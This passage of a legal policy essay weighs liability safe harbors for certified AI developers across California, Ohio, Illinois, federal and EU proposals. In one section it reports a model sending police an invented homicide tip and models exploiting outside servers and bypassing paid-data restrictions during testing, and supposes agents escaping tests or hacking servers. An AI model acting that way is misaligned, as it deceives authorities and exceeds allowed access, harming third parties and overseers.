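| Compliance evidence | Carelessness or a defect, as under current law | Yes | None |
| Presumption of due care that disappears | The same, after producing some evidence of carelessness | Yes | Summary judgment, if the family has no such evidence |
| Presumption that moves the burden of proof | The presumed fact is false, even where the developer normally has the burden | Yes | Summary judgment |
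| Presumption that only clear and convincing evidence defeats | The presumed fact is very probably false | Yes, unless courts apply the presumption to the complaint | Summary judgment, more often |
| Affirmative defense | An exception, once the developer proves its certificate | Perhaps only on the certificate and the exceptions | Early summary judgment, or dismissal if the certificate is on a public register |
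| Immunity | An exception, if there is one | Usually none | Motion to dismiss |

### Compliance evidence

American courts already let a defendant argue that it followed a safety standard. The usual rule for products appears in section 4 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). Restatements are summaries of the law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and professors. Courts often follow them but don't have to. Under section 4(a), a product that violates an applicable safety statute or regulation is defective as to the risks the rule was meant to reduce. Under section 4(b), a jury may consider the product's compliance with such a rule but may still find the product defective.

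Courts make the same distinction between violation and compliance in negligence claims. According to the law review article *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability*, they treat violating an official standard as negligence in itself but complying with one as only evidence, because they regard official standards as minimums. Critics of the tort system wanted compliance to carry more weight, but the Restatement's drafters declined to change the rules. Chambers' practice guide *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) still says that a jury can typically consider compliance but that compliance does not rule out a finding of negligence.

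Section 4(b) covers statutes and government regulations, not a private certifier's standard. Without new legislation, courts would probably admit a certificate as evidence of good industry practice. Juries have long been free to find that an industry's practice is too lax. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though few tug owners supplied radios.

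The Restatement's commentary does allow a court, occasionally, to treat compliance as conclusive. The standard should be recent, address the exact issue in the case, and come from a thorough process that drew on real expertise. A certifier's standard might meet those conditions, but the commentary concerns standards that a legislature or agency has adopted. The law professor Geistfeld (2023) argues that a single principle explains when courts change tort law to fit a regulation: they do so if the regulation rests on a policy decision relevant to the claim. On that principle, courts would have fairly weak grounds for deferring to a private standard unless the legislature had reviewed it or had clearly decided that certifiers should set the level of care.

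In the hypothetical case, admitting compliance as evidence changes the lawsuit little. The family still gets discovery and must still prove negligence or a defect by a preponderance of the evidence. The developer shows the jury its certificate, and the family responds with the engineers' test results. If those results didn't exist, the certificate could be quite persuasive, because juries have little else to measure a frontier developer against.

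In some courts the jury would not hear about the certificate. Pennsylvania excludes compliance evidence from strict product liability cases, and its Supreme Court left that rule in place in *Sullivan v. Werner*, a suit against a scaffold maker. Justice Mundy (2023) announced the court's judgment that the evidence "remains inadmissible". Because strict liability depends on the product rather than the developer's care, a Pennsylvania developer might be unable to use a certificate of proper care against a claim of defective design.

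### Presumptions

Under a presumption, the court accepts one fact because a party has proved another. Here the developer proves that it held a certificate, and the court presumes that it took due care. The kind of presumption determines what the family must then do.

The weakest kind of presumption, called a "bursting bubble", disappears as soon as the other side produces evidence against it. Federal Rule of Evidence 301 makes this the default in federal civil cases, but state law determines a presumption's effect when the injury claim arises under state law, even in federal court. California's Evidence Code recognizes this kind and a stronger one that shifts the burden of proof.

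A disappearing presumption of due care gives the developer almost no protection in a negligence case, because the expert report that the family already needs to survive summary judgment is also enough to remove the presumption.

The family already has to prove negligence, so moving the burden of proof matters only where the law puts a burden on the developer. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), for example, a California plaintiff who shows that a product's design caused the injury can require the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A presumption that certified models are not defective would shift that burden to the family, but a presumption of due care would not, because a careful manufacturer can still produce a defective design. A drafter therefore has to decide what the court should presume (care, the absence of a defect, or the absence of any liability)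 and how strongly.

A presumption becomes a serious obstacle when only clear and convincing evidence can overcome it. California judges tell juries that this standard means "highly probable". Suppose the engineers had never noticed the dosing errors, and the verdict depended on which of two experts was right about whether reasonable testing would have found them. A jury that thought the family's expert was 60 percent likely to be right would find for the family under the ordinary standard and for the developer under the higher one. Many disputes about frontier models will involve similar disagreements, because experts have had little time to agree on what good practice is.

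The higher standard can also end the case before trial. Since *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby* (1986), federal judges have had to apply it at summary judgment. If a judge thought no reasonable jury could find carelessness highly probable, the developer would win without a trial, even if a jury could have found it more likely than not.

A presumption is a rule about evidence, so in principle it shouldn't affect the complaint, which the family files before discovery. But in suits by employees whose retirement plans held their employer's falling stock, federal courts used to presume that the plan's managers had acted prudently. Several appeals courts applied that presumption to the complaint and dismissed cases before discovery. The Supreme Court abolished the presumption in *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014). The family in the invented case, which has only the answer on the phone, would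 do badly if a court applied the safe harbor's presumption to its complaint. A legislature that wants plaintiffs to have discovery should say in the statute that the presumption doesn't apply to a motion to dismiss.

### Affirmative defenses and immunity

Although the developer has to prove an affirmative defense, this form is usually stronger than a presumption, because evidence of carelessness cannot overcome it.

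The strength of the defense depends on what the developer has to prove. A legislature could require the developer to prove that it followed the certifier's standards throughout and disclosed every serious problem it knew about. The family would then get discovery on those points, and in the invented case the developer would lose the defense when the test results came out. If a valid certificate were the only requirement, the test results would not affect the defense.

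Judges normally can't dismiss a complaint because of an affirmative defense unless the facts establishing it appear in the complaint or in a reliable public record. A state register of certified models could well count as such a record. Without a register, the developer would move for summary judgment early and ask the judge to put off all other discovery. The family would ask for time to look for evidence that an exception applies, and the judge would have considerable discretion over how much to allow.

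Immunity bars the claim even if the developer was careless, and a judge will often apply it on a motion to dismiss. The family would have to allege facts that fit an exception before seeing any of the developer's files. Some immunities also protect defendants from the trial itself. One is qualified immunity, which protects officials sued over constitutional violations. Under *Mitchell v. Forsyth* (1985), an official who is denied it can often appeal immediately, while a defendant who loses on an ordinary defense usually cannot. If developers had the same right, a family that won the first ruling could wait another year or more before its case moved forward.

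### Limits on damages

A cap on damages does not change the rules for deciding liability. The family must still prove the same case, discovery takes place, and the jury reaches a verdict. The judge then reduces any award above the limit. A legislature can cap the whole award or only non-economic losses, and it can use the cap alone or combine it with any of the other forms of protection. The advantage of a cap over immunity is that the public still learns what went wrong.

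Some state constitutions restrict damages caps. Ohio's forbids any law that limits the damages recoverable for wrongful death, so an Ohio cap could not reduce the hypothetical family's award, though it might reduce the award to someone who survived the same overdose. Because the clause concerns the amount of damages, a rule that bars the whole claim might be allowed, although a bereaved family would have good reason to challenge it under the same clause.

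A bar on punitive damages is narrower still. It leaves compensation intact and would matter in this case only because the developer hid the dosing errors. Ohio has such a bar for manufacturers whose products complied with government safety standards, except those that fraudulently withheld information from a regulator. Any bar tied to certification needs a similar exception for developers that mislead their certifiers, because otherwise a developer could hide problems to get certified and then use the certificate to avoid punitive damages for hiding them.

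### How California's clause changed

On March 26, 2025, McNerney replaced the contents of SB 813, a bill about occupational therapists' patient records, with the AI certification scheme, according to the texts in CalMatters' Digital Democracy database. In a suit for personal injury or property damage, "it shall be an affirmative defense to liability" that the model or application held a certificate when the plaintiff was harmed. The defense did not apply to claims of intentional misconduct.

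The California Senate Judiciary Committee told legislators that the bill provided "near total immunity". A developer would still have had to raise the defense and prove that it had a certificate, but not that it had been careful, or even that it had kept to the certifier's standards after the audit. Strong evidence of negligence would not have defeated the defense.

The committee gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its fleet of self-driving vehicles. The company notices serious safety problems but puts the vehicles on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Neither the company nor the software's developer would be liable, because a company that ignores a danger does not necessarily intend to hurt anyone. The bill's only penalty was that the certifier could lose its state designation. The three consumer and public-interest groups that opposed the bill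 added that the defense would hold even if the certifier had already begun to withdraw the certificate.

The family in the invented case would have had to claim intentional misconduct, probably that the developer fraudulently concealed the dosing errors. California courts require a complaint alleging fraud to describe it in specific detail. Those details were in the developer's files, which the family could get only through discovery, so the exception would probably have been useless to them. The committee's description was accurate in substance for any plaintiff without inside information.

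McNerney agreed to replace the defense, and the committee approved the bill 10 to 0 on April 29, 2025. The new clause, in the May 1 text, created a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had "exercised reasonable care". A plaintiff could overcome it by introducing "admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption".

The bill's presumption gave developers very little, although it looked like a compromise between a shield and no shield. The plaintiff only had to introduce evidence against it, which suggests the kind of presumption that disappears once such evidence is introduced. A developer could have argued that it was the stronger kind, which shifts the burden of proof. California's Evidence Code gives that effect to presumptions that serve a broader public policy, and the bill's findings endorsed reducing litigation risk to encourage innovation. But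 winning that argument would have changed little, because plaintiffs suing for negligence in California already have the burden of proof on reasonable care. The presumption also had no obvious application to claims of defective design. It might have influenced a jury that heard a judge mention it, and it could have helped developers in the unusual cases where the law presumes that the defendant was negligent.

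The Senate Appropriations Committee warned that the presumption might encourage lawsuits and make them more complicated, at a cost of about $10,500 for each day in court. A rule that could only help developers seems unlikely to encourage people to sue them. The concern about complexity is more reasonable, since the parties would have had new issues to argue about, such as whether the certificate covered the version of the model that caused the harm.

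The appropriations committee held the bill on May 23, 2025, and it did not move again that year. McNerney's amendments of January 5, 2026 deleted the presumption, and on January 27 the Senate passed the bill 31 to 7 with no liability protection in it.

That date is easy to miss in the legislative staff papers. The Senate floor analysis of January 2026 lists the bill's provisions without a presumption, but its cost section repeats the old warning about one, as does the analysis from the end of August. The January analysis also quotes TechNet's objection that the scheme "lacks clear incentives", which was fair because the audit was voluntary and no longer brought any legal benefit.

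The law's sentence on audits was added in July, in amendments that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described for its July 1 hearing. It made an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a suit alleging that an AI system caused harm. Two changes on August 24 loosened it. The audit must now follow a standard "identified" under the law rather than a "published" one, and the sentence no longer specifies an audit of "the system or model". The final text at GovBuddy defines an AI audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. If an AI system's answer led to a death, the developer could therefore offer the jury an audit of its compliance procedures, and the family could reply that nobody had tested the system's answers.

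For negligence claims, the clause mostly codifies the ordinary rule and extends it to private standards. It could matter more in strict liability cases. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), the California Supreme Court had already allowed evidence of industry custom in some of those cases, and the clause makes it harder for a plaintiff to argue that an audit is irrelevant, an argument that might succeed in Pennsylvania. Plaintiffs can also use the clause, for instance to introduce an audit that found a problem the developer did not fix. They cannot win on that alone, because the law creates no liability "solely for failure to comply with a standard".

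The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed the final bill partly because of this clause. It objected that "identified standards" was undefined and that the clause might turn voluntary audits into a "de facto expectation". The first objection has some force. The state agency must "identify and consider" existing standards when it writes the criteria for certifiers, and a court will have to decide whether every standard on that list counts. The second is also plausible, since an injured person's lawyer would want to ask why a developer skipped an audit that its competitors had passed. But the clause makes an audit relevant only if it took place, so a judge could still exclude evidence that a developer never had one.

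### Ohio's presumption against liability

H. B. No. 628, as introduced in the Ohio General Assembly, contains what it terms a rebuttable presumption against liability. It applies if the model had a licensed certifier's verification at the time of the injury and if the injury came from a risk that the verification covered. To rebut it, the plaintiff must prove two things by clear and convincing evidence. One is that the defendant did at least one of the following:

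- engaged in intentional, willful or reckless misconduct
- obtained the verification through material misrepresentations or omissions
- failed to keep to what it had told the certifier
- failed to meet a condition of the verification
- failed to tell the certifier about new risks, known weaknesses in its safeguards or other required information
- failed to carry out a correction that the certifier had ordered

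The other is that this conduct was a proximate cause of the injury.

Ordinary negligence is not on the list, though evidence of carelessness would rebut a true presumption of due care. In Ohio, a family with undisputed proof that the developer tested its model carelessly would still lose, unless the carelessness also broke a promise or condition connected with the verification. The clause is in effect an immunity with exceptions. It protects developers slightly less than California's March 2025 defense, because it would let people sue reckless developers and those that deceived their certifiers, but much more than any presumption that proof of negligence could overcome.

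The hypothetical family might qualify for one of the exceptions because the developer did not tell its certifier about the dosing errors. To prove that, the family would need the test results and the developer's correspondence with the certifier, so much would depend on whether the judge allowed discovery before ruling on the presumption. The bill does not address the timing of discovery.

The family would then have difficulty proving causation. To show that the failure to disclose led to the death, they would have to prove to a high probability that the certifier, if told of the errors, would have ordered a fix or withdrawn the verification in time rather than accepted the risk. The best witness on this is the certifier, which has an interest in defending its own work. If the developer had disclosed the errors and the certifier had done nothing, the family would probably have to prove recklessness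 instead.

A plaintiff also could not rebut the Ohio bill's presumption by showing that the certifier's standard was too weak. Texas law presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product complied with a mandatory federal safety standard that governed the risk, but plaintiffs can rebut this presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate to protect the public or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented relevant information. The Ohio bill would give a private certifier's standard more protection from challenge in court than Texas gives a federal regulation.

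Ohio's legislators could fix much of this with three changes. They could add inadequate standards to the grounds for rebuttal, let plaintiffs prove concealment by a preponderance of the evidence, and require a developer that concealed information to prove that disclosure would not have prevented the injury. A developer that dealt honestly with a competent certifier would keep most of its protection. The family would no longer have to prove what the certifier would have done, and it could challenge a certificate based on poor standards, which were the main worry of California's trial lawyers.

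### Europe's presumptions for injured people

The European Union uses presumptions to help injured people rather than to protect developers. Its new Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software as a product. Injured people do not have to prove fault, but they must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. In several situations, the court must presume part of that case unless the defendant disproves it.

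Once a claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. When a defect is established and the harm is typical of it, the court presumes causation.

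The presumption most relevant to AI concerns technical complexity. The court must presume a defect, its causal role, or both when the claimant shows that what is to be presumed is likely but would be excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure. Under the directive's preamble, people suing over an AI system should not have to explain its specific characteristics to show this difficulty. In Europe, the family in the invented case could point to the fatal dose, ask for the test results and argue that the app had obviously malfunctioned. The developer would then have to produce evidence that its model was not defective.

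A certificate would not create a presumption in the developer's favor. Courts consider safety requirements when deciding whether a product is defective, but compliance is not conclusive, much as under section 4(b). The directive also prevents national laws from excluding or limiting a company's liability under it, so a member state could not adopt Ohio's clause for these claims. The closest thing to a general shield is a defense for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, and it would not help a developer whose own engineers had found the errors.

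The comparison has limits, because European claimants generally have much weaker rights to an opponent's documents than Americans do, and the presumptions partly make up for that. An American plaintiff normally has the burden of proof but can use discovery to get evidence from the defendant's files. A safe harbor that ends the case before discovery would leave her without those documents or a presumption to replace them.

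## Setting which harms, defendants and conduct are covered

Legal protection, however strong, helps a developer only in the cases it covers. Ball proposes a full safe harbor for certified developers, while Ohio's bill offers only a presumption. But the family in the health-app case would probably do better under Ball's rule, because it applies to harm from other people's misuse of a model, and the user who died had only asked an ordinary question. Ohio's presumption would apply if the developer's verification covered medical errors, and the family would then need clear and convincing evidence to overcome it.

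Two other proposals set different boundaries. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would protect frontier developers from liability for catastrophes. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, a bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers when doctors, lawyers or other licensed professionals rely on a faulty AI tool. Neither bill depends on certification. A developer qualifies mainly by publishing documents about its model, and no independent auditor has to confirm that they are accurate.

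| | Ball's proposal | Illinois SB 3444 | RISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a developer qualifies | Passes a yearly audit by a licensed certifier | Publishes a safety protocol, follows it up to release, and publishes a transparency report | Publishes a technical description of the model, its governing instructions and a guide to its known failures |
| Harms covered | Harm from misuse by others | Harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or from crimes a model commits without meaningful human intervention | Errors in an AI product that a licensed professional uses to serve a client |
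| Size of the harm | Any, or only below a threshold such as $500 million | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | Any |
| Protected defendants | Certified frontier developers | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations or $100 million to train | Developers, including companies that sell another firm's model under their own brand |
| Claims covered | Tort only | Any liability for the harm | Civil liability, except for fraud or knowing misrepresentation |
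| Fault that defeats protection | Recklessness, deceit or gross negligence | Intent or recklessness | Recklessness or willful misconduct |
| Later events that end protection | Loss of the certificate, or of the certifier's license | None within the developer's control | Failure to update the documents within 30 days, if that failure causes the harm |

### Misuse by others and the developer's own conduct

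Ball also draws a comparison with an electricity company, which may have to pay if a power line it neglected starts a fire, but not if a customer misuses electricity. Ball's safe harbor therefore does not cover ordinary corporate accidents or any harm from a developer's own use of its models. Ball thinks OpenAI could face tort liability, and probably should, if one of its models escaped from a secure test and began defrauding people online.

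In a milder but similar case, Anthropic disclosed on October 9, 2026 that its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). In an automated test in July, the company had told the model to make up tasks on randomly chosen webpages and perform them. The instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a filter caught the tip as spam before it reached detectives. Anthropic's disclosure also described models that exploited software flaws on outside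 servers and got around restrictions on paid data.

The false tip probably gives nobody a claim, because a negligence plaintiff needs a real loss. But suppose one of those servers had belonged to a clinic, the intrusion had corrupted its prescription records, and a patient had died. The patient's family could sue Anthropic despite a safe harbor like Ball's, since Anthropic was running the model itself and no user had misused it. SB 3444 would not protect the company either, because one death is far below its threshold, and the RISE Act would not apply to an internal test that served no professional's client.

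The harder cases involve a customer who does nothing wrong. A shopkeeper might tell an AI agent to collect a competitor's published prices, and the agent might break into the competitor's server to get them. Ball's outline of a safe harbor covers "misuse by others that results in tortious harm", so it should not apply here, because the shopkeeper did not misuse the agent. If the shopkeeper had written "get them however you can", the developer would argue that this was misuse. A statute would have to define misuse much more precisely than the outline does. Otherwise, a developer could argue that anyone who broke its terms of service had misused the model, including a suicidal teenager who talked a chatbot out of its safeguards. Defining misuse as use intended to harm or defraud someone else would prevent that.

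Even with that definition, a misuse shield would greatly limit strangers' ability to recover damages. It would probably bar the claims of the Tumbler Ridge families and of the woman in *St. Clair*, unless they could prove that the company had been at least grossly negligent. The shield would be most valuable to developers that release their models' weights, because they cannot watch for misuse or cut off a dangerous customer afterward. Ball argues that any liability for misuse would work like strict liability for these developers, since a court could always find that a company that kept its weights private had taken more care. That is a reason to give them separate safety standards, as Ball suggests, but less clearly a reason to make strangers bear the losses from a decision that the developer could not reverse.

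### Small harms and catastrophes

Ball would prefer a safe harbor with no upper limit, but says legislators could cap it at a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage or a set number of deaths. Above that threshold, the developer would have either a presumption of reasonable care or no protection. SB 3444, by contrast, would protect developers from liability only for very large accidents.

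SB 3444's threshold is too low to justify by arguing that victims may lose little because they could never have collected the largest claims in full. At the $6 million per death used earlier, a developer worth $50 billion could in principle fully compensate the families of about 8,300 people, but the bill would begin to protect it at 100 deaths. In an accident between those sizes, the families of those killed would lose money that the developer could have paid.

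Either kind of threshold also makes liability change abruptly at the cutoff. Under SB 3444, a careless but not reckless developer could owe $594 million if its model killed 99 people, and nothing if it killed 100. In a borderline case, the developer's lawyers would try to prove that more people had been seriously hurt, and the victims' lawyers that fewer had. Under Ball's version, victims would want to show that the damage was above $500 million. Ball acknowledges that damages are hard to estimate without the lawsuit that the safe harbor is meant to avoid, and suggests that the statute name a neutral party to estimate them first. That would add a proceeding, probably with its own experts, before injured people learned whether they could sue.

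A legislature could avoid SB 3444's cliff by applying the protection to part of the damages instead of the whole case. For example, the developer would pay the first $1 billion and have protection only above that. This is a damages cap, so it would be subject to the constitutional limits some states place on caps.

The statute also has to define what counts as a single incident. If criminals used one model to cheat 10,000 people of $60,000 each, the total loss would be $600 million, but each fraud on its own would be far below Ball's threshold. The Future of Life Institute's model bill adds up the harm over any 12-month period.

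SB 3444 limits protection by the type of catastrophe as well as its size. If a person used a model to run a cyberattack that did $2 billion in damage, the developer would have no protection, because a human directed the attack and it involved none of the listed weapons. If the model had carried out the same attack without meaningful human intervention, the developer could qualify. This is close to the opposite of Ball's rule, which would protect a developer when a customer misused its model but not when the model escaped from a test. Ball's rule is easier to defend on this point because, when no human user is at fault, the developer is usually the party best placed to have prevented the harm and often the only one a victim can sue.

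### The dispute over SB 3444

OpenAI supported the Illinois bill in the spring of 2026. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its Global Affairs team testified for it and argued against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). A company spokesperson said OpenAI supported such approaches because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

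Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). "All liability" was an exaggeration, because developers would still have been liable for smaller harms and for harms they caused recklessly. Anthropic backed a competing bill, SB 3261, that would have required public safety plans and incident reports and made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

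Two law professors told Munis that SB 3444 asked too little of developers. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that a company's state of mind typically does not matter when it does something highly dangerous. Courts apply that rule to activities such as blasting but have not yet applied it to AI development, so Lior's argument is about what the law should be. Weil called the bill "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers nearly complete protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement.

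The requirement was weak, but Munis overstates this slightly in writing that the bill had no way of enforcing the safety plan. A developer had to follow its own protocol before release, and a victim who proved that it had not could defeat the protection. But the developer wrote the protocol, could redact it to protect trade secrets, and did not have to meet any minimum standard of safety. It could also skip both publications for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference from one it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a similar protocol could instead qualify by agreeing either to follow the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose models or to give a federal agency access for testing. Only the federal agreement guaranteed an outsider access to the model, and it did not require the developer to pass the tests.

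Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI Project said that 90 percent of people polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The question, as Wisor described it, mentioned no conditions on the exemption, so the poll is better evidence that voters oppose immunity than that they would reject every safe harbor. Cunningham, the bill's sponsor, wrote in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief.

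OpenAI withdrew its support for the protection in May. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes Niedermeyer's written testimony to the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". Niedermeyer said OpenAI had backed the bill for its contribution to national standards, and that some people took the company's silence on liability as an endorsement. That explanation is hard to accept in full, because the protection was the bill's central provision and publication was a condition for getting it.

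SB 3444 missed its last committee deadline, and on May 22 the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee without a recorded vote (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed SB 315, the successor to SB 3261. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The law requires third-party audits from 2028, and only the attorney general can enforce it (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*). Illinois therefore adopted an audit requirement without offering developers a safe harbor in return.

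### Developers and deployers

California's original defense attached to the certified model, so any defendant could use it. In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's example of the self-driving fleet, the fleet company could have used the software developer's certificate to escape liability for ignoring serious safety problems, even though only the developer had passed an audit. The committee also read the defense as protecting careless end users.

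Shielding the fleet company is very hard to justify, because a certifier that examines a model learns nothing about how a later buyer will behave. McNerney's amendments limited the replacement presumption to developers, so the fleet company would have faced an ordinary negligence suit. Ball's safe harbor also protects only developers, and Ball would leave self-driving cars entirely to existing law.

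A rule that protects only developers leaves deployers, many of them small, as the main target of lawsuits. Ball worries that current law makes developers the target instead. Manus, an AI agent from the startup Monica AI, ran partly on Anthropic's models, and Ball expects that people harmed by a product like that would sue Anthropic, regardless of who was more to blame, because it was the easiest legal target. If Anthropic were protected, they would have to sue the startup. That may be fair if the startup removed a safeguard, but it is much less fair if the startup used the model as instructed and had no way to find the flaw.

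A legislature could protect a deployer that used a certified model within its certificate's limits and did not know, or have good reason to know, of the danger. The fleet company would fail that test. In the invented case, the app company would probably pass if the certificate allowed medical use and nobody had reported dosing errors to it. The family might then have nobody to sue, so a legislature that protects deployers has even more reason to provide compensation another way.

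Deployers often modify the models they buy, so it can be unclear whose product the certificate covers. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), would make a deployer liable as a developer if the deployer made a "material and substantial change" to the product. A safe harbor could use the same test, so that a company that substantially changed a certified model would need its own certificate.

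The RISE Act defines developers broadly enough to include a company that sells someone else's model under its own brand. Suppose a doctor, rather than the patient, had asked the health app for the dose and then prescribed it. If both companies had met the bill's conditions, the family could sue only the doctor. That allocation is fairly reasonable, because doctors owe their patients a duty of care and usually carry malpractice insurance. But the bill covers only professionals who use "independent professional judgment" with their tools. If the doctor had copied the answer without thinking, the family could argue that the immunity did not apply, and the companies could lose their protection because of conduct they could not control.

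### Tort claims and statutory claims

Ball's safe harbor applies to tort claims but not to claims under civil rights, consumer protection or environmental statutes, because Ball thinks the protection should match what the certifier checks. If legislators wanted certifiers to examine models for discrimination, Ball would give developers matching protection from civil rights claims.

The principle is sound, but plaintiffs can often describe the same injury in more than one way. Someone defrauded with a model's help might be unable to sue the developer for negligence but able to allege that it falsely advertised its safeguards. If such claims often succeeded, developers would have paid for audits and received little in return. California's original defense avoided this problem by covering any civil claim for personal injury or property damage. The California Senate Judiciary Committee pointed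 out that it would therefore have restricted lawsuits under SB 243, a companion chatbot bill then before the legislature, even if a certified chatbot had encouraged a user's suicide. The defense could have taken away most of the right to sue that SB 243 would create.

A drafter can limit the safe harbor's reach by listing the statutes it affects. False advertising laws should stay off the list, because a certifier that tests a model does not check what the company tells its customers. The safe harbor should also leave the attorney general free to enforce the law against certified companies.

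State safe harbors have a geographical limit too. Courts often apply the law of the place where an injury happened, so an Illinois statute might not protect a developer from lawsuits by the families of people who died in Missouri. Ball prefers a federal law partly because it would set one standard for the country. The federal RISE Act would override state-law claims that fall within its immunity.

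### How much fault defeats the protection

Under all these designs, a developer would lose its protection if it committed certain kinds of misconduct. Courts generally treat conduct as reckless when someone knows of a serious risk, or of facts that make the risk obvious, and goes ahead without a good reason. Gross negligence is an extreme departure from ordinary care, and a plaintiff can prove it without showing that anyone knew of the danger.

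In the invented case, the family's claim would depend on which design applied and how the developer tested the model. If the engineers saw the fatal doses and released the model anyway, a jury could find recklessness, which would defeat every protection in the table but would not have defeated California's original defense, which made an exception only for intentional misconduct. If the company sold the model to health apps without testing a single medical question, a jury might find gross negligence, and only Ball's rule would clearly let the family sue. If the company tested the model but asked too few questions, the family could prove ordinary negligence at most and would lose under every design in the table.

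An exception that depends on what a company knew is less likely to apply to a company that avoids looking for problems. The California Senate Judiciary Committee raised this concern about deployers of certified models. Adding an exception for gross negligence reduces the problem, since a failure to look can itself be an extreme departure from ordinary care. It also gives developers less certainty, because lawyers can allege gross negligence in almost any serious case, and whether the carelessness was extreme enough is often a question for the jury. The gross negligence exception is probably still worth including, because without it a developer could have the most protection on the risks it had investigated least.

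SB 3444 covers harm that a model "caused or materially enabled", but its exception applies to a developer that recklessly caused the harm and does not mention enabling it. If terrorists used a dangerous model to make a biological weapon, a developer that had recklessly released the model could argue that the terrorists caused the deaths and that it had only enabled them. A court might well reject that argument, but drafters can prevent it by using the same verbs in both provisions.

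### Matching the certificate to the harm

A certificate is evidence of care only about the things the certifier examined. Ohio's bill accordingly limits its presumption to risks that the verification covered. California's original bill had no such limit, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that a certifier could build its plan around one part of the AI market and then certify models in any other. If a certifier had tested the invented developer's model for help with bioweapons and hacking but never for its answers about medicines, the certificate would still have defeated the family's claim under that bill.

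Under a rule like Ohio's, the developer's protection depends heavily on how broadly the certifier describes the risk. A certificate for "physical injury" would cover nearly everything, while one for "overdoses of the twenty most common painkillers" would cover very little. The developer and the certifier it pays would both have reasons to prefer the broad description. To counter this, a statute could require a public certificate listing the certifier's tests and assumed uses, and shield the developer only from liability for harms those tests could reasonably have detected.

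The certificate must also apply to the right version of the model. Ball would have certifiers approve the company rather than individual models, since developers update their models almost weekly. McNerney's amendments instead had certifiers approve particular models and applications. Certifying the company could protect it from liability for a model that nobody outside the company had tested, but certifying each version could leave a developer without protection after a minor fix. The original SB 813 handled updates sensibly by making certifiers set technical thresholds for the changes that required a new certificate.

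### When a certificate lapses or a certifier withdraws it

Under California's original defense, a developer needed a certificate in force when the plaintiff was injured. That date is easy to check, but the developer's care or carelessness may have come much earlier. A company could release a badly tested model in January, get it certified in May, and be protected from a claim over a death in June, even if the poor testing caused the death. The defense would not cover a June death if the company had tested well in January but let its certificate expire in May.

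The three consumer and public-interest groups objected that a developer would stay protected until decertification was finished, and gave the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally brings down a passenger plane. A statute could address this by suspending the protection as soon as the certifier notifies the developer of a serious violation, and restoring it if the developer shows that the certifier was wrong.

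Protection under SB 3444 depends mainly on what the developer did before release. A developer that published its documents and followed its protocol until release, then stopped monitoring the model, could keep its protection unless its later conduct was reckless. Under the RISE Act, developers must keep updating their documents, within 30 days of deploying a new version or finding a new and material failure. If a developer discovered on March 1 that its medical model was doubling doses, it could say nothing and still have immunity for a death on March 20, unless its silence was reckless. It would lose immunity for a death on April 10 if the missing warning was a proximate cause. Thirty days is reasonable for revising a technical document but too long for warning doctors about a fatal error, and a statute could set a much shorter deadline for dangers to life.

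Under Ball's proposal, a developer can also lose its protection if the state revokes its certifier's license. The developer may have done nothing wrong, so the statute should continue its protection for a short period while it looks for another certifier. A developer that obtained its certificate by hiding a danger should get no grace period, and its protection should be void from the day it hid the danger, so that people injured before anyone discovered the deception could still sue.

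## Working out what an injured person loses

The California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in 2025 that immunity provisions "force injured parties to absorb losses for which they are not responsible". Immunity could cost the family in the health-app case at most the $6 million in losses it can prove. Its actual loss depends on how likely it would be to win without the safe harbor and on whether any lawyer would still take the case with the safe harbor in place.

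### The objection from trial lawyers and consumer groups

Consumer Attorneys of California objected that the safe harbor would matter most when a certifier's standards were poor, because courts can already count compliance with good standards in a developer's favor. The group told the committee that when standards are inadequate, injured consumers "should not be stripped of their rights through an unjustified affirmative defense".

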